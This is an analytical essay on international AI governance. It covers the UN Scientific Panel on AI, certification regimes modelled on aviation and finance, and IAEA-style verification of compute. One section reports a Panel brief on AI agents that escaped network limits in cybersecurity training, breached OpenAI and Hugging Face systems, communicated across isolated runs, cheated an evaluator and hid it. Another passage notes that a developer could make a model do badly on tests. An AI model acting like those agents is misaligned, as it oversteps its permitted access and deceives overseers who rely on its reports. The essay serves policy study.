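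The report is most useful where it sets conflicting evidence side by side. On jobs, for instance, it reports a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and almost no effect in Danish data. The members suggest that different institutions may explain the difference, a possibility that a minister would not see from either study alone.

In the preliminary report of the UN Scientific Panel on AI, members declare "broad" agreement and add that nobody has to endorse every point, but they do not say who disagreed or about what. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, object that the Panel's mandate is to document disagreement as well as consensus. They ask it to set out competing views and state its confidence in each finding, which the IPCC does with a fixed scale of terms. They also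 point out that the Panel warns about developers testing their own products and then relies heavily on evidence from developers and people close to them. Both criticisms seem fair, though the second is hard to remedy as long as the Panel cannot demand better data.

They are also uneasy about the prominence of frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which mirrors the research interests of some of the Panel's best-known members. That is a weaker complaint on its own, since those subjects may deserve the space. But the Panel did not explain how it chose its priorities, so readers cannot tell. (Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, so this is not criticism from someone opposed to the idea.)

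### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

The next publication by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, was about a single event. It reports that between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around the limits on their network access and broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets for download. The agents communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The Panel's summary draws on disclosures by both companies and an investigation by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models.

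The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released the brief on 21 September, about two months after the activity ended. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three factors that researchers had long warned could together make people lose control of an AI system: a goal at odds with what people want, enough ability to pursue that goal, and surroundings that do not prevent it. He said all three had now come together outside a laboratory. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was, but it concluded that stopping these agents did not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones.

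The brief is also relevant to the case for international bodies because the Panel noted that such failures can spread across borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. The Panel reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, as options for governments, but made no recommendations.

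Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, think the Panel drew the wrong lesson. In their view, the agents did what their developer had built them to do, taking harmful shortcuts because they had a fixed goal, few legitimate ways to reach it and weak barriers. Tucker and colleagues would rather hold the company liable, which would not require settling contested questions about catastrophic risk. They also criticise the brief's language. The brief explains early on that words such as "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply a human-like mind, but later says that agents "willingly" gave up reward to help their group.

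The two accounts are more compatible than the argument suggests. Agents can follow the incentives of their training exactly and still do something their developer didn't want, and the Panel uses "misaligned" for goals that conflict with human intentions. The Panel also wrote that the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity had been neglected. It discussed liability too, but saw difficulties in proving causation, defining reasonable care and covering losses too large for one firm.

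A non-prescriptive panel can influence policy through its choice of what to write about. A government that sees the case mainly as careless engineering will turn to the courts and to security rules, while one that mainly sees a flaw in how companies train agents may want limits on the training itself. The Panel prescribed neither, but its choice of case and title makes the second reading more likely. Its procedures for choosing what to write about therefore matter more than the resolution seems to assume.

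### Independence and missing rules

Oweke's analysis focuses on those procedures. He argues that a scientific panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility. Too much government involvement damages its credibility, and too little can make its findings irrelevant to policymakers. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval. The General Assembly could not agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and left them out. The panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs, up to five elected members, had to both write and administer the rules, working with colleagues who met mostly online and most of whom had no UN experience.

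In February, Britain asked the Panel to agree on how it would write reports, use evidence and manage disagreements, and to publish what it agreed. In July, Tucker and colleagues found that the preliminary report still did not explain how the members had decided on content without consensus.

Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the talks on the Panel, that bloc wanted governments to have a modest channel for guiding the Panel's administration and more say over who joined, while richer countries opposed any such influence. His concern about too little government involvement is therefore close to one side's position, but the drawback is real. The Panel's findings need no UN review or approval, which makes them quicker to publish and probably franker, but also means that no government has accepted them.

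Before the Assembly adopted the resolution, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise in which experts would draft the annual report and a separate advisory council could review it and add footnotes. Governments on the council could have recorded their objections without changing the scientists' text, but the resolution did not include such a council.

Independence from companies is a more familiar problem. According to Oweke, four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms. He doubts whether the Panel can be free of the firms' influence, since critics have accused some of these firms of suppressing their employees' research. But the 2023 paper proposed including people who work at the cutting edge, and the Panel's own figures show that companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. A panel with no industry scientists would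 know less about the systems it has to assess. Four out of 40 seems tolerable if the members' interests are public and members step aside where they have a stake.

Readers cannot currently see Panel members' conflict-of-interest disclosures. Resolution 79/325 requires candidates to disclose conflicts when they are nominated and members to keep doing so, but it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues found none in the July report. They compare this with the European Medicines Agency, which puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and with the IPCC, where a standing committee reviews confidential ones. Either system would be an improvement, and the Panel could adopt one without asking the Assembly.

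Money and staff raise similar questions. The General Assembly provided no new budget, so the work relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. The July report names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose wealth comes from technology. The report does not state how much each gave or on what conditions. The members are unpaid, which may make it hard for experts from poorer countries to take part, according to *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance*, a sceptical piece from the American think tank AEI.

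According to Oweke, governments also did not want the UN's digital office to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on several agencies. By September that office was coordinating the secretariat, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO. The Panel maintains that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work. Outsiders have no good way to check whether a donor or official has altered a finding, though none of this is evidence that one has.

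### How to tell whether a panel changes policy

Publicity is a poor measure of the Panel's influence. Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the brief on Hugging Face came out, so the Panel clearly has access to governments, but governments can listen and still do what they had already planned.

A change of position by a reluctant government would be much better evidence. If the United States, which voted against the Panel, began to require companies to report breaches like the one at Hugging Face and cited the brief as a reason, that would be hard to explain away. A similar rule in the EU would prove little, because the EU had already decided to make providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents. To credit the Panel, one would need to find its specific definitions or proposals in the new rule, or officials who said it had changed their minds.

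Another test of the Panel's success would be whether rival states use its findings. The Panel would have done what Ho and colleagues hoped for if American and Chinese negotiators both accepted a finding and argued only about the response. If each side accepted only the findings that suited it, the Panel would have given them more to argue about without narrowing their dispute.

Another sign would be a formal link between findings and rules, like the one in the Montreal Protocol. States could agree, for example, to review their testing requirements whenever the Panel reported a new dangerous capability. Climate policy shows why such a link matters. The IPCC's first assessment, in 1990, helped bring about the UN climate convention two years later, yet global emissions kept rising for decades. Members of the Montreal Protocol acted faster, but their task was easier because few companies made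 the ozone-depleting chemicals and substitutes soon became available.

The Panel's first full annual report is due in May 2027. In the session that opens that September, the General Assembly may decide whether to continue the Panel's mandate.

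## The case for common standards and certified jurisdictions

A scientific panel can warn that AI models are getting better at breaking into power grids, but another body has to decide what their developers must do in response. "International Institutions for Advanced AI" assigns this task to a proposed Advanced AI Governance Organization. Even without the power to inspect data centres, the organisation could help countries adopt sound regulation and make their rules compatible.

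### What common standards would do

Ho and colleagues expect common standards to save national regulators work. A regulator in a small country, for example, would not have to work out which dangerous abilities companies should test for. Standards would also put pressure on governments without such a rule to adopt the one their neighbours accept. Countries that start from the same standards should then find it easier to agree on further rules and to accept each other's products.

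Trager, Harack and colleagues argue in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that companies have their own reasons to want common standards. Adapting a product to each country's law is expensive, and firms under strict rules want their foreign competitors to face the same ones. That second motive probably helped win American industry's support for the Montreal Protocol. AI companies also have reason to worry about accidents elsewhere, since one disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, as Chernobyl did with nuclear power.

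Trager and colleagues want states to agree on minimum standards for threats to public safety, where they think states' interests overlap most. They do not want identical laws everywhere. The EU, for instance, could keep protecting privacy more strictly than the United States does.

Some governments would need help to reach even that minimum. After ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, found a serious safety concern in a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained Kyrgyz officials on site, and others offered courses in France, Britain and Singapore. ICAO later announced that Kyrgyzstan had resolved the concern.

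### How aviation, shipping and finance check states

ICAO audits governments, not airlines. By January 2025 it had audited 187 member states, which oversee 99% of international air traffic, according to ICAO. The auditors work through a standard list of questions, such as whether a country has an adequate aviation law and enough qualified inspectors. A state's score is the percentage of applicable questions on which the auditors find it satisfactory.

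States averaged 68.67% in the audits of 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*. They scored lowest on resolving the safety problems they had identified (57%) and next lowest on monitoring the airlines and others they had licensed (63%). An AI certifier that checked only a country's laws would miss failures of this kind.

States agree in advance that ICAO will publish their audit results. If auditors find that a state is creating an immediate danger by letting an airline or airport operate below minimum standards, ICAO declares a "significant safety concern" and sends the details to all its members. The audit produces a score and possibly a warning, although Ho and colleagues write of ICAO certification. ICAO cannot ground airlines, and each government decides how to respond to the results.

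Those decisions can restrict a country's airlines for years, as happened in Thailand. In 2015 Thailand reportedly satisfied only 21 of 100 criteria in an audit, and ICAO declared a safety concern, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. The US Federal Aviation Administration, which does its own assessments against ICAO's standards, downgraded Thailand the same year. Thai airlines could not start or expand services to the United States until the agency restored the rating in April 2025, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025). The Thai regulator, CAAT, had to correct 36 findings in the last reassessment alone.

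The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, audits how states apply its shipping rules but has no enforcement powers either. But Trager and colleagues explain that if a state falls short, other countries can detain its ships or refuse them entry to port. Foreign ships also have a reason to avoid that state's ports, because they may face expensive inspections and delays at their next stop.

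The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up, writes rules against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. In its "mutual evaluations", assessors check a country's laws against 40 recommendations and use 11 outcomes to judge whether the laws work in practice. The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on one of two public lists.

A country on FATF's "grey list" commits to fixing its weaknesses by agreed deadlines and reports on its progress. FATF does not ask other states to apply extra checks to these countries' transactions (*Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026), though banks may still treat a listed country as riskier. It does ask for extra checks on countries on the "black list" and, in the worst cases, for countermeasures. In June 2026 Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined the grey list while Algeria and Namibia left it, according to the New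 Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026). Iran, North Korea and Myanmar remained on the black list.

Listing seems to work best on countries that have business to lose. FATF has called for countermeasures against Iran since February 2020, but Iran's five reports in 2024 and 2025 showed no material change in its action plan (FATF, 2026). Sanctions had already cut Iran off from much of the world's banking system.

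Trager and colleagues cite encouraging figures for these regimes. Civil aviation had 41 accidents in 1944, when governments founded ICAO, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. The share of countries complying with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. Neither figure is strong evidence that certification works. Aircraft improved enormously over those 75 years, and ICAO's audit programme is only about 25 years old. FATF's figure measures compliance with its rules, and Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell whether money laundering has fallen. The regimes do show that states will let outsiders audit their regulators and publish the results.

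### The International AI Organization

In August 2023, a month after the first paper, Trager and colleagues proposed a body of this type for AI. Their International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify jurisdictions by checking that a state had put agreed standards into law and could enforce them. The state's own regulator would deal with the companies. Three of the paper's twelve authors, Trager, Allison Carnegie and Lewis Ho, had also co-written the first paper, and two others worked at Microsoft.

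The arrangement would keep most commercial and military secrets within each country. If an international agency tested the most advanced models itself, its staff would learn how companies build them, and rival governments would try to obtain that knowledge. If national regulators did the testing, the IAIO would need much less technical knowledge, though still enough to write good standards. Trager and colleagues suggest that it copy the IAEA, where states share intelligence with a few trusted staff in confidential briefings. A state could also recommend a standard without explaining the discovery behind it, though other states would then have less reason to accept it.

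The standards might require each country to license three things:

- Models trained with more than a set number of calculations, for example 10²⁴. Developers would submit their plans before training, and they or outside testers would assess the risks.
- Companies that use more than a set amount of computing power for training. They would have to show that their security was good and that they had followed earlier rules.
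- Data centres above a set size, for example 1,000 advanced chips. They would account for their chips and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

The last licence helps enforce the others, since a developer that avoids the regulator still needs somewhere to train its model.

Certified states would penalise uncertified ones through trade. They would ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified jurisdiction. The ban could cover a car whose driving software was trained in one, for example. Certified states could also refuse to export AI chips, models and other inputs to uncertified ones. They would need to agree not to undercut each other, so that a buyer refused by one could not buy from another.

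Trager and colleagues would like to make bans on trade with uncertified countries a condition of certification. Punishing a rule-breaker is usually expensive, so each government would rather leave it to the others. Under this rule, a state that kept trading with uncertified countries would risk its own certificate. But founding states would have to accept more obligations from the start, and if one large market left, others could follow.

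Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that the regime could begin with agreement among "just a few major players". These founders would agree on the first standards, and the trade bans would draw others in. The fuller report also recommended using a global summit to set milestones, with the structure agreed within six months. That was ambitious, but 52 governments had negotiated the convention behind ICAO in about a month in 1944.

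The IAIO would not cover AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence or intelligence. Private companies were building most of the leading models, and arms control is slow and often fails, so Trager and colleagues did not want civilian rules to wait for it. They also hoped that civilian standards would influence military systems, which depend on many of the same suppliers.

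National laws often make the same exception. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that exemptions for defence and national security recur across its sample, and that governments often regulate those areas through unpublished documents. This is a bigger problem for AI than for aviation because the same general-purpose model can serve both an army and a bank, whereas an airline has little use for a fighter jet. A government that disliked the civilian rules could put its most advanced project under its defence ministry, where the IAIO would have no right to ask about it.

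### When a state would join

In the earlier blackout example, state C could not make state A regulate the company whose model the attacker used. Certification would give C some influence if enough of A's other customers joined in. Invented numbers can illustrate how many might be enough.

Suppose four states outside the organisation, D, E, F and G, each earn $10 billion a year from exporting AI products and goods made with AI. If members ban those goods, an outsider loses a share of the $10 billion equal to the members' share of the world market. Joining means paying for a regulator and slowing companies down for tests, which would cost D $3 billion a year, E $4 billion, F $5.5 billion and G $9 billion. A state joins if the ban would cost it more than joining would.

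The founders have 35% of the world market, D has 10%, E 15%, F 10% and G 30%.

| Members | Share of world market | Outsider's yearly loss | Next state's cost of joining | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 35% | $3.5 billion | D: $3 billion | Joins |
| Founders and D | 45% | $4.5 billion | E: $4 billion | Joins |
| Founders, D and E | 60% | $6 billion | F: $5.5 billion | Joins |
| Founders, D, E and F | 70% | $7 billion | G: $9 billion | Stays out |

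Each new member makes staying out more expensive for the rest, so an organisation whose founders start with 35% of the market doubles in size. If the founders had only 25%, an outsider would lose $2.5 billion by staying out. That is less than even D's cost of joining, so nobody would join.

A ban on chip exports would make staying out more expensive. If the ban cost G another $3 billion a year, G would lose $10 billion in all by staying out, so it would join. The ban would not have this effect if G could make good chips itself.

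G, which has 30% of the market, could also retaliate by banning members' goods, which would cost D, E and F $3 billion a year each. Membership would then cost F $8.5 billion a year, while leaving would cost it $6 billion, so F would leave. E and D would follow for the same reason, and only the founders would remain. A large state outside the regime can therefore drive members out, which is why the regime depends so heavily on whether the leading AI states would take part.

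The example leaves out the benefit of safer AI, which would make joining more attractive, and the founders' losses when they give up foreign goods. But it suggests why trade might succeed where a published standard would not. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study which found that international treaties with a trade component were much more likely to have their intended effects.

### Objections to standards and certification

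International standards take a long time to write, and AI changes quickly. Ho and colleagues accept this and suggest faster procedures, partnerships with expert bodies and, for urgent risks, smaller groups of states. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) recommend that certification schemes emphasise requirements of lasting value, such as ethics training for developers, and adjust the technical ones as AI changes. A rule that regulators must have every new leading model tested before release would last longer than a list of particular tests. But the low scores ICAO gives for resolving safety problems show that a country can have the right procedures and still not act on the problems it finds, so the certifier would have to look at results too.

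Deciding which AI systems count as advanced is also harder than recognising an aeroplane, because people already use AI for almost everything, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago may now be widely available. Trager and colleagues would use the amount of computing power in training as a first test, because regulators can measure it in advance and a high threshold leaves small companies alone. The measure becomes outdated as methods improve. If a new algorithm makes training ten times more efficient, a model trained with 10²³ calculations may fall below the threshold but be as capable as an earlier one that used 10²⁴. Trager and colleagues would adjust the threshold over time, but regulators would then need to know how efficient the best methods are, which companies may want to keep secret. They also acknowledge that a system built on an existing model can be much more capable than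 the model itself. A threshold seems good enough for deciding whom to examine first, but not for concluding that everyone else is safe.

Tracing AI through supply chains looks like the most serious difficulty. Customs officers who know where a ship came from still can't see which model helped design its engine. Other industries have dealt with similar problems. The Forest Stewardship Council certifies wood from responsibly managed forests, but certified and uncertified planks look the same. It therefore requires each company that handles the wood to be certified. Trager and colleagues mention techniques for recording the origin of digital files, but admit that software is harder to control than physical goods.

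Governments could limit the ban to AI models and to services that customers reach over the internet. That would be much easier to enforce, but uncertified states would lose less trade, so fewer would find it worth joining. In the example above, if only half of each outsider's $10 billion came from such products, the founders' ban would cost D $1.75 billion and D would stay out. An import ban also puts little pressure on a developer that lets anyone download its model for free, since it has no sales to lose.

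Banning imports might break trade law. World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements allow restrictions that protect life, health or essential security interests, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily or protect domestic industry in disguise. Trager and colleagues expect a restriction to face a "necessity test", in which a panel would consider how important the aim is, how far the ban contributes to it, how much it restricts trade and whether a less restrictive measure is reasonably available. They think well-designed controls would probably pass, partly because WTO rules favour measures based on international standards. This seems right for a ban on an untested model that could help people make weapons, but a ban on furniture because its maker used an uncertified chatbot would be much harder to defend. The appeal to international standards would also be weakest at first, when only a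 few founders had written them.

Finally, poorer states could lose access to AI because they cannot afford a regulator. Thailand took ten years to regain its rating, even though its large tourist industry gave it a strong reason to do so. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO monitor companies directly for any state that asks. The state would keep the power to punish violations but would not have to hire its own specialists. They would also reserve seats on the board for states without leading AI companies. Direct monitoring would remove much of the cost, but poorer states would still have no say in the first standards if a few rich founders had already written them. A country with few AI exports might also join mainly because it feared losing access to chips. Whether that is fair depends on how many of the standards a country with no large developers needs to meet.

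### Standards and reporting schemes in 2025 and 2026

Governments have not created an IAIO, but several schemes now do parts of the Governance Organization's work. ISO and IEC, whose members are national standards bodies, set AI standards. Their best-known one, ISO/IEC 42001, was still a draft when Trager and colleagues wrote, and came out in December 2023. It covers how an organisation manages AI, including how it assigns responsibility and assesses risks. Companies can pay an independent auditor to certify them, which provides some monitoring of compliance. Both the standard and the audit are voluntary unless a law or a customer requires them, and a certificate does not show that a particular model is safe.

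The G7's scheme relies on companies' own reports. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the OECD launched a framework for companies to report how they apply the code, and it publishes their answers. This is a mild form of monitoring, since the OECD does not check the answers against what companies do. Publishing the answers also gives some support for implementation, because companies can see how others have dealt with the same requirement.

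The most recent effort is the Paris declaration of 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists among the signatories nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Others can still sign, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026). This may explain why early press reports counted only six governments. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reported the next day that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

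The signatories promise to develop a common framework for testing the most advanced models, especially for risks of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. They will publish findings that are not sensitive in a standard format and build a shared public collection of them. This is work on standards, and the shared tools and methods would help put those standards into practice. Developers also promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Regular independent testing would count as monitoring, but the wording leaves companies a lot of room to decide when testing is appropriate.

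Governments and companies also commit to share timely information about serious cyber incidents and failures of control, and to classify incidents in the same way. For now they have agreed only to explore whether they need a new mechanism for this. Sharing this information would help with the aftermath of an attack, which none of the eight functions covers. The signatory governments also recognise that their laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

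The declaration contains no shared limits on acceptable risk, and Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thought it lacked means of enforcement. Its division of labour is nevertheless close to that of the IAIO. National authorities are to set or recognise standards and supervise companies' compliance with them. But nobody checks whether the authorities do their job, and a country that ignores the standards loses no trade. None of these schemes controls chips or other inputs either.

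Adding audits of governments would be a smaller step than adding trade bans, since ICAO and FATF already conduct such audits routinely. Britain wants to discuss international AI standards in a larger forum and plans to take them to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026).

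## The case for an inspecting agency, and whether compliance can be checked

Neither the Paris declaration nor the G7's reporting scheme would reveal that a government had lied. This matters little for rules that countries can follow with little sacrifice, but a government that slows its developers for safety needs to know that its rivals are doing the same.

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) compare the problem to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players both do badly because neither can count on the other. Reliable checks can make an agreement possible. For example, new ways of verifying missiles helped the United States and the Soviet Union conclude the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

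The lack of ways to check compliance already affects policy. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, report that American and Chinese lawmakers seemed to be retreating from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind each other. The United States also restricts chip exports to whole countries, which hurts harmless buyers as well. If it could verify how buyers used the chips, it could allow more sales while still keeping chips from foreign armies.

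Checks do not have to be perfect to deter cheating. Suppose a state would gain $100 billion by secretly breaking an agreement but lose $300 billion through sanctions if others found out. With a 20% chance of discovery, cheating earns it $20 billion on average. With a 30% chance, it loses $20 billion on average, so inspectors could miss 70% of violations and still deter it. But a state that expected a decisive military advantage might value success at $10 trillion, and the chance of discovery would have to exceed 97% to deter it. A rule that delays products by a few months is therefore much easier to police than a ban on technology that both sides think could win a war.

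### From self-reports to inspections

Ho and colleagues describe a range of monitoring methods. The least intrusive is self-reporting, as in the Paris Agreement, where countries report their own emissions. Developers could likewise register large training runs with an international body. This costs little and reveals few secrets, but a developer can cheat by leaving a run off the register.

Audits of states, like those of ICAO and FATF, go further. They can expose a weak regulator, but they would probably miss a government that was helping its own companies cheat. To catch that, inspectors would have to find large data centres and check what happens inside them. Ho and colleagues warn that the more intrusive the monitoring, the harder it is for states to agree on it.

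*Verification methods for international AI agreements* sorts the methods by how much they require of the suspected state. Satellites and other "national technical means" need little or no access. Inspections need the state's approval. Other methods depend on rules about advanced chips, such as a requirement to build monitoring into them. A cheating state can refuse inspectors, but Baker and colleagues point out that others can treat the refusal as evidence of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

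### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA's safeguards begin with a declaration. A state lists the type, quantity, form and exact location of the nuclear material at each facility (Krawec, 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*).

The agency then checks whether the amounts add up. If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg, it should have 550 kg left. If inspectors find only 540 kg, someone has to explain the missing 10 kg. The difference may be a measurement error, or someone may have taken the uranium to make a weapon.

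Inspectors visit to count and measure the material. Between visits, the agency relies on more than 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty that borrows heavily from nuclear arms control.

These steps work best for material a state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme that routine safeguards had missed. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, under which states provide more information and let inspectors look for undeclared material. Inspectors can also interview the people who run a site. The agency compares what it learns with news reports, scientific papers and intelligence from other governments, and reaches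 a conclusion about each country about once a year.

The IAEA cannot punish anyone. It refers apparent violations to states, mainly by reporting them to the UN Security Council.

Most of these steps have a possible counterpart for AI:

| Safeguards step | AI counterpart | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Declare material and sites | Register of chips and data centres | No international body can demand one |
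| Account for material | Count the chips and account for their working time | Forbidden use leaves the chips unchanged |
| Inspect, with cameras and seals | Inspectors, cameras, power meters and devices on network cables | Unproven equipment; risk to secrets |
| Search for undeclared material | Satellite images, chip sales records, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections | Small sites are hard to find |
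| Report to the Security Council | The same | The United States and China have vetoes |

Krawec rates a compulsory list of hardware as the least feasible of three tools examined in detail, because it requires a central authority. Voluntary reports by developers rank second. The most feasible is a public database of news, company announcements, patents and chip shipments, modelled on one that the IAEA updates twice a day. Independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. But a state that wanted to cheat would try to keep its project out of all these sources, which makes the database one of the easiest tools to evade.

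Accounting is the step that differs most from nuclear inspection. Enriched uranium stays enriched, and processing it leaves particles that inspectors can find years later, but a chip looks the same after forbidden training as it did before. Inspectors would therefore have to account for how the chips' time is used as well as for the chips themselves. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators declare their computing jobs and that inspectors compare the total with an estimate from power meters and other sensors.

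Even a small error in that estimate could hide a large amount of computation. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the estimate can be off by 5%, the operator can hide 360,000 chip-hours a month. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, that is about 5 × 10²³ operations. The same percentage error in a data centre ten times as large would hide ten times as much.

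The agency would also have to reach conclusions more often than once a year. A developer can train a powerful model in about three months, so an annual conclusion might come long after someone had finished the model and copied it elsewhere.

### What OpenAI asked for

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders suggested two ways to coordinate the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or everyone could agree to limit how much the most advanced AI improves each year. An agency like the IAEA would back that agreement and inspect the largest projects.

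OpenAI wanted the agency to concentrate on threats to human existence and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries. This seems wise, because the American and Chinese governments will not agree on political speech, but neither wants to lose control of an AI system.

The post did not explain how the agency would check a limit on yearly improvement. The agency would need an agreed measure of capability, and a developer could hide its best model or make it do badly on tests. The post also suggested tracking chips and electricity use, which inspectors can check much more easily.

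OpenAI's leaders doubted that a ban on superintelligence would work. They wrote that stopping it would require "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail. Their doubt is compatible with their support for an inspecting agency, because supervising a few enormous, publicly known projects requires far less information than making sure nobody anywhere is running a secret one.

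### A draft treaty to halt superintelligence

Scher and colleagues tried to design the harder kind. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to cause human extinction. They want to halt progress towards it, perhaps for decades, through a coalition led by the United States and China. Their main provisions are:

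- States would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They would also ban further training above 10²³ operations for models that existed before the treaty.
- For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, developers would show officials their code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve in writing.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. States would register these groups within 120 days and update the register every 90 days.
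- If the coalition suspected a hidden site, its government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. Each country would face at most 20 such "challenge inspections" a year.
- States would restrict research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips.

The limits are very strict. Developers had already used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. Yet the operator in the accounting example could secretly reach 10²⁴ in two months. Inspectors would therefore need much better measurements than those in the example, or other ways to see what the chips were doing.

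Either the United States or China could veto a challenge inspection of its own territory, which is a serious weakness. Inspections require consensus on the executive council, whose first members are those two countries. The Chemical Weapons Convention is tougher, since an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues rely instead on each country's intelligence services to keep watching the other. If one country vetoed an inspection, the other would at least know that something was wrong.

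Even 24 hours may be too long. Officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site, but someone inside could send a trained model out over a cable. Transferring a trillion-byte model would take less than 15 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

The coalition also has a secrecy problem, because its technical staff would have to pass everything they learned to the American and Chinese governments. Companies in each country would therefore risk revealing their training data and code to the other. This would be less damaging than it sounds, because these runs could use only methods on an approved list. The IAIO, by contrast, would leave the inspection of companies to their national regulators.

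Scher and colleagues concede that governments lack the political will for such a treaty, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), an earlier MIRI report, raised the possibility that no treaty would be needed. If strict export controls and very strong security preserved America's lead, the United States could govern the most advanced AI through domestic law, at least for a while. That period might be short, since Scher and colleagues thought in late 2025 that an American pause would let Chinese companies catch up within about six months.

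### Where the chips are

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the earlier report explains that verifiers would want to know where AI chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do. Chips are easiest to locate when a project needs many of them.

A training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 29,000 chips if it lasted 100 days. This assumes chips that can each do 10¹⁵ operations per second but achieve only 40% of that speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. Each chip would then do 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, or about 3.5 × 10²¹ in 100 days. With cooling and other equipment, the chips might draw 40 megawatts, as much as a small town.

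But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues cite a tenfold fall in cost every two years. At that rate, the same model would need only about 2,900 chips two years later. The figure is rough because part of the fall comes from cheaper hardware, and cheaper chips are not always faster.

Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that counts only better methods. In it, Anson Ho and co-authors found that the number of operations needed for a given ability falls about threefold each year. The result is almost the same, since two years of this make a ninefold reduction:

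| Years later | Chips needed for 100 days | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts |
| 1 | 9,600 | 13 megawatts |
| 2 | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 3 | 1,100 | 1.5 megawatts |
| 4 | 360 | 0.5 megawatts |
| 5 | 120 | 0.2 megawatts |

Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more. They are unsure about 1,000 and think finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A project that would be hard to hide today might therefore become hard to find in three to five years. A developer willing to train for longer could avoid detection sooner, since a 300-day run needs only a third as many chips as a 100-day run.

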